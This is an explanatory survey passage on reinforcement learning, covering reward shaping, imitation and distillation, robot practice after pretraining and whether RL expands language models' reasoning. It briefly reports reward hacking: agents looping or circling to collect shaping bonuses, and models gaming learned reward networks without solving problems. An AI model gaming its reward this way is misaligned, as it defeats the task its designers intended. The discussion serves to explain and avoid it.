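Suppose the robot arm starts three steps from the person who wants the cup and earns a reward of 1 for delivering it. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the cup closer. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the person earns bonuses worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, plus 0.81 for the delivery, for a total of 3.52. But moving one step forward and one step back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, so the best policy under the new reward never delivers the cup. In the 1990s, an agent that earned rewards for cycling towards a goal learned to ride in circles for the same reason.

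Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how good the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the cup, let Φ be minus the number of steps left, so that it rises from −3 at the start to 0 at delivery. The first step forward adds 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 to the reward, and stepping back to the start subtracts 0.7.

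| Steps left along the path | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total of the extras | Discounted reward for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 | 0.66 |

The extras add up to 3 either way, so only the delivery reward separates the two paths, and it favours the direct one. The same cancellation happens on any path of T steps. Each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the first and the last:

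F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't affect. The bonuses therefore don't change the best policy, even if the designer's guesses were poor. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

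The potential has to be 0 in every final state, including failures. If a designer gave a high potential to the spot next to the person and left it high when the cup fell there, they would be rewarding the arm for carrying the cup over and dropping it.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential. In the example, an arm that drops the cup on its first step gets the whole 3 at once, which could mislead it early in training. The ideal potential is each state's true value, which here is 0.81 with three steps left, 0.9 with two and 1 with one. Every correct move then earns 0 in total, while stepping back after the first move loses 0.17 and dropping the cup at the start loses 0.81. The arm therefore gets immediate feedback on each mistake, as with the buzzing lock. However,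 a designer who already knew these values would have little need to train the agent.

In Q-learning, potential-based shaping rewards act as a prior about value that experience can correct. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but has the potential added to its initial value estimates.

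On complicated tasks the benefit can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping barely sped up learning on a humanoid robot compared with ordinary hand-written bonuses, although its results depended less on the size of the bonuses. Extensions of the method can also lose the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the potential is allowed to change over time, but that one technique for converting any bonus into a potential changed the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines further doubts about the guarantee when training uses replay buffers, learned value functions or rescaled rewards. For example, if the potential changes during training, the bonuses already stored in the buffer may no longer cancel out.

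### Recordings of someone who can do the task

If a person can do the task but can't say how good each state is, recordings are easier to provide than a potential. In imitation learning, the policy π learns to make the recorded actions likely by minimising

−Σ log π(a | s)

over the recorded states and actions. AlphaStar and VPT both began this way and then improved through RL.

Imitation relies on recordings that cover the situations the agent will meet, but experts mostly record what happens when things go well. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. After the first mistake, it may be in a situation that no expert got into, where it is likely to make another.

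In DAgger, a widely used remedy, the learner acts and an expert supplies the right actions for the states the learner reaches. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a version in which people took over the controls when a robot went wrong. Across five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone into its box, the robots succeeded 36.3% of the time on average after imitating ordinary demonstrations and 81.0% after learning from these corrections.

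An agent can also learn from recordings and its own experience at the same time. Q-learning allows this because it can use anyone's actions, so each update can draw some of its examples from the recordings. But if the recordings contain only good actions, nothing in them corrects the network when it overrates a bad one. DQfD, short for deep Q-learning from demonstrations, therefore adds a penalty of

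max over a of [Q(s, a) + m · 1(a ≠ a_E)] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the expert's action, m is a fixed margin, and 1(a ≠ a_E) is 1 for any other action and 0 for the expert's. The penalty disappears only when the network rates the expert's action at least m above every alternative. This helps if the expert is right. If some alternative is better, the penalty pushes the agent away from it.

### Why the teacher's influence has to fade

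A trained agent can be a more convenient teacher than a person, because it can give a probability for every action in any state the student reaches. A student that combines distillation with RL minimises

L = L_RL + λₜ · D(π_T ‖ π),

where L_RL is the ordinary RL loss, π_T is the teacher's policy and π the student's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they differ. The weight λₜ sets how much the teacher matters at step t of training.

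Suppose a state has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the teacher picks the better one 10% of the time. If L_RL is minus the expected reward, we can calculate how often the student will pick the better action after minimising the loss.

| Weight on the teacher, λ | How often the student picks the better action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

If the weight stays at 1, the student will continue to choose the wrong action about two-thirds of the time, no matter how long it trains. So the weight should start high and fall during training. A high weight helps at the start because the student has not yet learned anything about rewards, and even a mediocre teacher is right more often than chance in most states.

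Agarwal and colleagues transferred Atari skills from a DQN agent (the teacher) to a larger, more modern agent (the student). When the student only imitated the teacher, it ended up about as good as the teacher. When it also learned through RL, with a fixed weight on imitation, it did better but soon levelled off. It kept improving only when that weight fell during training.

### Reincarnating an old agent

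That experiment was part of their work on "reincarnating" RL, their name for reusing what earlier agents learned instead of starting over. If the new agent has the same design as the old one, a researcher can copy the weights and continue training. Agarwal and colleagues took on a harder case, in which the old agent provides only a policy and some recorded experience, and the new one learns values and may have a different architecture. They wanted a method that didn't depend on the old agent's design and needed less experience and computing than starting over. They also wanted the new agent to eventually work without the old one, because otherwise each new generation would have to keep all its predecessors running.

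The main test gave each student 10 million frames of Atari play, a fortieth of the teacher's 400 million, along with the teacher's last million recorded steps. Methods that relied on the teacher during play phased it out by frame 6 million. Five existing approaches did poorly.

| Method | How the student uses the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Mixes the teacher's recorded steps into each update | Slightly better than starting from scratch |
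| JSRL | Takes over partway through episodes that the teacher begins | No better than starting from scratch |
| Offline pretraining | Learns from the recordings before it plays | About half the teacher's score, or slightly more |
| DQfD | Learns from the recordings with the margin penalty | Collapsed without the teacher |
| Kickstarting | Imitates the teacher on states from its own games | Got worse without the teacher and never passed it |
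| QDagger | Imitates the teacher on the recordings, then on its own games | Passed the teacher |

JSRL probably failed because the student took over in good positions that it couldn't have reached by itself, so it didn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that DQfD collapsed because imitation distorts the value estimates, since a network can rank the teacher's action first even if its values predict reward incorrectly. When the imitation penalty disappears, Q-learning starts to correct the values, and the teacher's action can lose its top rank in the meantime.

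QDagger, their own method, minimises

L = L_Q − λₜ · average of Σ π_T(a | s) log π(a | s),

where L_Q is the Q-learning loss and the sum runs over all actions. The second term is the distillation penalty from before, apart from a constant. To get a policy from its value estimates, the student gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours the best one. It first trains on the teacher's recordings, which teach it to reach the same kinds of states as the teacher. It then plays for itself, and the teacher corrects it on the states it reaches while λₜ falls to zero. QDagger beat the teacher in 75% of runs.

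The researchers then used reincarnation to redo several years of Atari research with less computation. They started with a trained DQN of the original 2015 design and continued its training with a newer optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and longer reward targets. After 20 million frames, it matched a DQN trained from scratch with the newer optimiser for 400 million. They then used QDagger to pass its skill to a 15-layer network with a better algorithm. This student beat its teacher within 5 million frames. When trained from scratch, the same network needed about 50 million more frames, or two days on one graphics chip, to catch up.

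In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the reincarnated agent was ahead of an agent trained from scratch for the first 10 million steps, after which the two performed about equally well. The head start saved 10 to 12 hours of computing per run, which matters mainly to someone who plans many runs.

The third test was a simulator of high-altitude balloons, which can only move up, move down or stay put, and have to find winds that blow the right way. The teacher, Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days on a large company system. None of the new agents matched it when trained from scratch for 50,000 episodes. With QDagger, one design matched Perciatelli and another beat it. But copying Perciatelli's weights and continuing to train them worked better than either. Perciatelli had trained over a wider part of the world than the simulator covers, so its weights probably held knowledge that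 its recorded behaviour in the simulator didn't show.

How well students performed also depended on their teacher. Better teachers generally produced better students, but two DQN teachers with similar scores produced students of different quality.

### Pretrained features and world models

Reincarnation passes on a skill for one task, while pretraining on a broad collection of data can pass on more general knowledge, such as what objects look like and how they move.

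Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed the internal features of such a model into a short list of numbers, then trained a small network on that list by RL. When they replaced the list with features from a standard image-recognition network, the robot inserted an Ethernet plug only half as many times in the same period. Both networks were extensively pretrained, but the image-recognition network had learned to tell things apart in photographs, which is less useful for lining up a plug.

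World models can transfer too, although a model that predicts well one step ahead may be no good for planning. For example, Lee and colleagues tested a network pretrained on tables of data. When it had only 20 real steps to learn from and had to predict 20 steps ahead, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its own predictions soon made up most of the data it was predicting from, so its errors compounded. With 500 real steps, its long-range predictions were much better.

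To transfer between bodies, a model has to describe the world in terms that don't depend on the body. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on videos of people. The models use the position of the wrist, how far the hand has closed and how points in the scene move, which also apply to a gripper. When a robot failed, the models proposed and ranked corrections, and the robot trained on the results. Average success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

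An agent still needs new data to learn the details of its particular robot and surroundings. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet, a world model that learned from recordings of many kinds of robot and then needed a few examples from each new one. Practice inside the model improved success on real robots by 24–30%. *VLAW* (2026) improves a robot's policy and its world model together. The world model became accurate on tasks where the robot had gathered new data, but the tests covered only five kinds of task.

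### Language models as advisers

A language model trained on text about everyday objects and tasks can pass some of that knowledge to an agent without controlling its motors, for example by proposing what the agent should do next. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rate how much each of a robot's existing skills would help with a spoken request. It multiplied each rating by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot was. This lowers the score of skills that would help but are unlikely to succeed, such as picking up a sponge when there isn't one in the room. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 requests and carried it out successfully for 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

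A language model can also write the reward as code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write candidate reward functions for simulated robots, trained an agent on each one, and returned the results to GPT-4 so that it could improve the functions. The final rewards worked better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This saves human effort but still takes a lot of training, since each search trained agents on 80 candidate rewards. The method also needs a separate, reliable measure of success to choose between candidates, because a badly written reward can change the goal, as the careless bonus for the cup did.

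*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to estimate how close each state is to the goal. This estimate serves as the potential. If the model is wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

### Robots that practise after pretraining

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined several of these methods in π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model that improves through practice. They started with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. For each new task, such as making espresso, they showed it more demonstrations and then let it practise. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

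The reward is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure. A second network learns to predict the total from any point, V, so for an attempt that will succeed, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The training program then scores each action by its advantage, which looks N steps ahead:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now).

Suppose V is −200, and 50 steps later it is −100. The advantage is −50 − 100 + 200 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If V had reached only −180, the advantage would be −30.

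The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, with an extra input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative, so it learns what both kinds look like. Every human correction is labeled positive, on the assumption that the people who step in are right. When the robot works, the input is always set to positive.

Practice more than doubled the rate at which the robot made espressos and folded varied laundry, and cut failures on these tasks by about half. In another test, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts about 50% faster after two rounds of 300 attempts, without any human corrections. That is far fewer attempts than agents use to learn Atari games, but the robot could already fold most of these clothes before it started practising.

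Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, kept the large model fixed and trained only a small network to adjust its movements. If ã is the movement that the large model proposes, the small network chooses a movement a that minimises

−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where Q estimates the chance of success, discounted for time. At the minimum, a differs from ã by the slope of Q divided by 2β. The robot therefore moves a little way from the proposal in whatever direction looks better.

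Success on the hardest part of driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. After RL, half of the robot's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press the plug against the socket and wiggle it, which none of the demonstrators had done. Each task required between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. β stayed fixed throughout, so a student can surpass its teacher without dropping the teacher if the better movements are close to the teacher's. The robot probably could not have learned a completely different way of holding the plug.

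*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses more robots and no value function. The policy imitates the fleet's successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the method finds moments in successful attempts that resemble the situation just before the failure, and trains on those moments more often. Average success on the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, and the final rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than that of people operating the same robots by remote control. In the largest experiment, 96 robots packed phones for just under seven hours, or about 660 robot-hours. People still had to judge every attempt and reset the table.

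The fleet also outperformed Xu and colleagues' method by an average of 12.3 points, but their method used a single robot for practice, so the comparison doesn't show which approach learns more from the same experience.

### Forgetting, and failing to look

Practice can also make a trained robot worse. The policy for packing phones succeeded 79.2% of the time before the fleet started practising. After practice with 16 robots, it succeeded 86.7% of the time, but only 64.2% when it imitated past successes at random instead of concentrating on those related to failures. With eight robots, it fell below its starting rate even with the full method. Human corrections could also make a policy worse on three of the five tasks when they came from just one robot, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to that robot and its one operator.

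Training on new data can erase old skills because the same weights hold both, and the training loss doesn't penalise forgetting a skill that the new data doesn't require. Freezing the large model, as Xu and colleagues did, prevents this entirely but limits how much the robot can change. Amin and colleagues instead restart each round from the original pretrained weights and train on all the data collected for the task so far, which they found useful for avoiding drift.

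A pretrained policy strongly favors certain actions, which lets the robot succeed on its first day but can also keep it from discovering a better method. Suppose a faster way to pick up the cup requires three unusual actions in a row, and the policy gives each a probability of 1%. The robot will try the whole sequence about once in a million attempts. An agent choosing at random among four actions would try it once in 64 attempts, or about 15,000 times as often.

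Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little and rely on chance variation and human corrections to find new solutions. They consider this reasonable when the starting policy already acts sensibly. Corrections help because a person can steer the robot through all three unusual actions in one go, and the value function can then learn that those actions were worth taking.

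## What does reinforcement learning add to a pretrained language model?

Language models, like the robots that practise after pretraining, already have some of the skills they need when RL begins. RL can raise their scores on maths and programming problems several-fold. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches the models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

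### Rewards from an answer key

Much of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, an approach called RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it runs the model's code against a set of tests, so nobody has to read the solutions.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A solution received one reward if its final answer was right and another if it kept its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself, and it decided against using a neural network to score solutions because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

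The training algorithm, GRPO, then gives each solution an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the solution's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative one less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and we ignore the format reward, the advantages are as follows.

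| Right solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If one solution in a group of 16 succeeds, the update strongly reinforces it. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of a success in a group of 16. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training problems about 1.6 times, so it would probably never have produced a success on such a problem unless something else raised the pass rate first.

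RL training on some problems can raise or lower a language model's pass rate on others, because the same weights produce all its answers. Much of the dispute about what RL adds is about whether the pass rate rises or falls.

### What "zero" means

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) defines "zero" RL training as RL applied directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Developers normally fine-tune the model on worked solutions before RL. DeepSeek skipped this stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

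DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model's responses grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach.

DeepSeek's model began reinforcement learning (RL) with knowledge from pretraining. The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes a base model with 671 billion weights, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a great deal of maths and code, so the model had already been trained on many examples of people reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The supplement describes the model's exploration as "independent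 of human priors", but this can only refer to the worked solutions that DeepSeek left out after pretraining. The starting score of 15.6% amounts to two or three successes in every 16 attempts at an AIME problem, so RL had many successful attempts to reinforce.

Longer responses are also weak evidence of better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect responses longer and longer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that RL made small models more accurate without making their responses noticeably longer or adding words such as "wait".

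DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Keeping to one language is a human convention that a reward for correct answers does not enforce. DeepSeek trained the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for staying in the right language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

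### How much pretraining does RL need?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion weights, saved copies along the way and applied RL to each copy. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. RL raised this to about 18%. The researchers showed the model eight solved examples before each question, so the low starting score wasn't just a failure to understand the format.

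Four billion tokens is roughly 25,000 novels, but DeepSeek's base model was trained on 3,700 times as much text. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. With at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone did about as well on GSM8K as the usual method of training on worked solutions and then applying RL.

The result at 4 billion tokens comes from a favourable run, so it shows that RL can work this early but not how often it does. With copies of the model saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when the researchers changed only the random seed. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful one, but the reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%, all of it for using the right format.

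The pretraining text was also unusually helpful, since a fifth of it was high-quality maths. On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL still improved the early copies, but its results stayed behind those of the usual sequence throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to close this gap. A model four times larger scored higher before and after RL but didn't gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of maths-rich text increased the gain substantially. More than a billion of those tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model got its worked examples during pretraining instead of afterwards.

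Making more attempts per problem did not substitute for this preparation. On both easy and hard problems, training with 64 attempts per problem reached about the same level as training with 5, but used more computation.

RL can also start too early when the training text contains a complete method. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find the parity of 50 bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. Parity is very hard to learn from answers alone. A quarter of the training examples showed the calculation one bit at a time, and the rest gave only the answer.

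After enough pretraining, the network copied this mixture. In a quarter of its responses it worked through the bits and was right, and in the rest it guessed and was right half the time. Its most likely response was a guess, so it scored 50% when judged on that response alone, even after about 10 million examples. RL then raised that score to 100% very quickly.

A simple version of RL that keeps only correct responses shows why. Out of 100 responses, 25 are worked through and correct, and 37.5 are lucky guesses, so worked responses make up 40% of the correct ones. If the network learns to imitate all the correct responses, that share rises to 57% in the next round and 73% in the round after that, because the odds of a worked response double each time.

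When RL began too early in pretraining, the responses sometimes grew longer but the network didn't learn to solve new examples, presumably because it hadn't yet learned to carry out the steps. A guess earns the reward half the time in this toy task, so the result doesn't establish how many pretraining tokens a language model needs. But both experiments suggest that RL works once the model sometimes uses a good method, as the theorems about coverage would predict. Bansal and colleagues could roughly predict a model's score after RL from how often it succeeded within several attempts before RL.

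### One success in many attempts

The usual measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

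| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

RL quadruples the score on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts the base model does better.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several families of models on maths, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude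 that current RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but also makes them lose some rarer solutions.

Luck could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on the AIME. The RL-trained model's rates were slightly lower. Some of the base model's solutions also revisited earlier steps, a behavior that DeepSeek had described as emerging during RL. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing, although those models had already had some fine-tuning before RL.

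This is good evidence about the RL methods of early 2025, on models with up to 32 billion weights. It doesn't rule out better results from other forms of RL, and Yue and colleagues suggest longer training and better exploration. Pass@k also gives a model credit for one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones. Such an answer is useful to a programmer who has tests to identify it, but pass@1 is the relevant measure for a student who asks a question once.

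### Why hard problems can get harder

Kim and colleagues sorted problems by how often a model with 1.5 billion weights solved them in 256 attempts before RL. RL raised the success rate by 36.6 percentage points on training problems the model had solved 65 to 128 times, and by 0.5 points on those it had never solved. Among test problems it had solved one to four times, RL left one in six with no successes.

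They attribute this to the zero advantages in failed groups. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, only the easier problems in the batch affect the update. Changes that help with those problems may make the already rare correct solution to the hard problem even less likely.

Even so, RL did more than repeat the model's existing successes. When Kim and colleagues trained the base model on its own correct solutions, its test score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. RL raised it to 74.8%. Training the base model on the RL-trained model's solutions raised it to 74.2%, so RL had found solutions that taught the model something more general. Kim and colleagues say the base model didn't produce solutions of this quality, but the experiment can't rule out that it produced them very rarely.

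Bansal and colleagues blame the loss of rarer solutions on the training on worked examples that usually comes before RL. In their experiments, RL after this training raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths experiments, and the RL-trained models still solved fewer problems than their base models when both were given many attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and some of Yue's base models needed hundreds to catch up. The early copies of the model that Bansal and colleagues trained were also much weaker than a finished base model and had more to gain.

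### Practising the steps separately

A model can fail at a long task even when it can do every step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step task in which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes the task in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes the task in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of attempts.

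The researchers tested this with four invented systems of symbols, such as a code for moving forwards and backwards along a line, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In each problem, the models had to combine symbols by the system's rules and give the result. The researchers trained them only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on chains of two to five.

Before RL, the models failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After RL, they could solve 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. A model's success rate on whole chains closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models lost much less.

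The design rules out practice on the long problems, so the improvement must come from better steps. But the design can't establish that the chains were impossible before RL. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the model could already produce the solution before RL.

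This objection matters less as tasks get longer. A model with a 0.5 chance of making each right move could in principle open the 20-move lock, but it would need about a million attempts, and nobody would run it that many times. Practice on single moves could reduce this to a handful. But such practice works only for tasks made up of steps the model can already sometimes do, and a hard maths problem may depend on an idea that the model never tries.

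### A little help at the edge

Cai and colleagues tried to use a curriculum to supply such ideas. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They chose ten problems that it solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it never solved, and had a teacher model write solutions to them. The model imitated these solutions and then practised by RL on a wider set of problems chosen to suit its current level.

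Across five models and three maths tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RL lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with gains for some models and losses for others. Before training, there were 538 pairs of a model and a problem it failed to solve. The curriculum made the problem solvable in 226 of these pairs, but 38 other pairs went from solved to unsolved, leaving 350 unsolved at the end.

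The curriculum combines teacher solutions, a choice of problems and RL, so the comparison with ordinary RL doesn't show which of the three extended what the models could solve. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. On a set of 500 competition problems, a base model with 8 billion weights solved 20.3% on its first attempt, and another that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved 15.2%. Kim's much smaller model solved 62.6% of what appears to be the same set. The tests may have cut off or rejected many good solutions. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish in time or to write the answer in the right place.

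### RL or a stronger teacher?

A small model can also learn by distillation from a stronger one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's small distilled models did better than the same models trained by RL. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled version of a 7-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the version trained by RL.

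The two models are the same size, but the distilled one learns from a teacher nearly a hundred times larger that was itself trained with pretraining and RL. Whether distillation is cheaper overall depends on how many students the teacher is used to train. A laboratory that wants to improve on the strongest existing model has no stronger teacher to distill from.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate a teacher's style of reasoning from its knowledge. They distilled a model using only questions it could already sometimes answer. Its accuracy rose, but it solved no more of the problems than before when given many attempts at each, and it got worse at the hardest ones, as it had after RL. DeepSeek's distilled model, which reportedly learned from 800,000 responses, did solve more when given many attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the set of problems a model can solve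 only when it adds new knowledge.

The number and variety of DeepSeek's examples may also have helped. Bansal and colleagues compared training on one solution per problem with training on about 23 different solutions to each of the same problems. Training on one solution gave about the same pass@32 as RL, while training on about 23 gave a higher pass@32 than RL.

In those experiments, imitation also lowered the models' scores on six tests unrelated to maths by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left them almost unchanged. When the researchers averaged an imitation update with an RL update at every step, the model kept its other abilities and had the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem. However, its pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

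### Using ordinary text as the answer key

Problems with known answers are scarce compared with ordinary text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, moved RL into the last part of pretraining by rewarding a model for thoughts that help it predict what a document says next. At a chosen point in the text, the model writes a short thought c and then predicts the next token, x. Its reward is

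r = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far),

where p is the model's prediction with the thought, and p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy without one. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A thought that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. The model therefore gets useful feedback even if it could never solve a whole problem.

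The researchers applied this to a pretrained model with 1.7 billion weights, using a billion tokens of text. Its average score on maths and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. Writing thoughts takes a lot of extra computing, but the method still did better when the researchers compensated by giving ordinary pretraining 35 times as much data. They then trained both models on the same worked solutions and with the same RL, which narrowed the gap from 5.2 points to 2.6.

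RLP doesn't need an answer key, but it depends on human writing. The model had already learned from a large amount of text before RLP began, and the reward for each thought depends on what someone wrote next.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use websites and other tools without giving them any reward. At each step of an expert's recorded session, the agent tries some actions of its own and sees what happens. If it enters an invalid date while booking a flight, for example, the page shows an error message. The agent learns to predict such results, or to explain why the expert's action was better.

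In eight environments, this method worked better than imitation alone, and it could match imitation while using half the expert data or less. Agents trained this way also did better after later RL. But the agent starts from a pretrained model and explores only from situations an expert reached, so it may learn little about parts of a website that no expert visited.

### Models that write their own problems

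A model can also write its own practice problems. In R-Zero, a 2025 method that Cai and colleagues cite, one copy of a pretrained model writes problems and another tries to solve them. If the first copy is rewarded most for problems that the second solves about half the time, the problems get harder as the second copy improves, much as an opponent improves in self-play.

Checking answers is harder than in Go, where the rules decide who won. If the problem is to predict what a program will print, a computer can check the answer by running the program. A maths problem in words comes with no answer key, so a system might treat the solver's most common answer as correct. This works as long as the solver gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, training will reinforce the wrong answer.

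R-Zero's full title describes a reasoning model "from zero data". As in the name DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "zero" excludes pretraining, during which the model learned from human text what a maths problem looks like and how people solve one.

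## Do pretrained models learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people?

On some newly invented games, the best language models of 2026 learned to win in about as few moves as people, and on one well-known test they eventually needed fewer. They did this by reasoning about what had happened so far, without changing their weights. It is less clear how much of their speed came from pretraining, because these models had also been trained with RL, reasoned at length between moves and often had help remembering.

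### Thirty-two people and eight models

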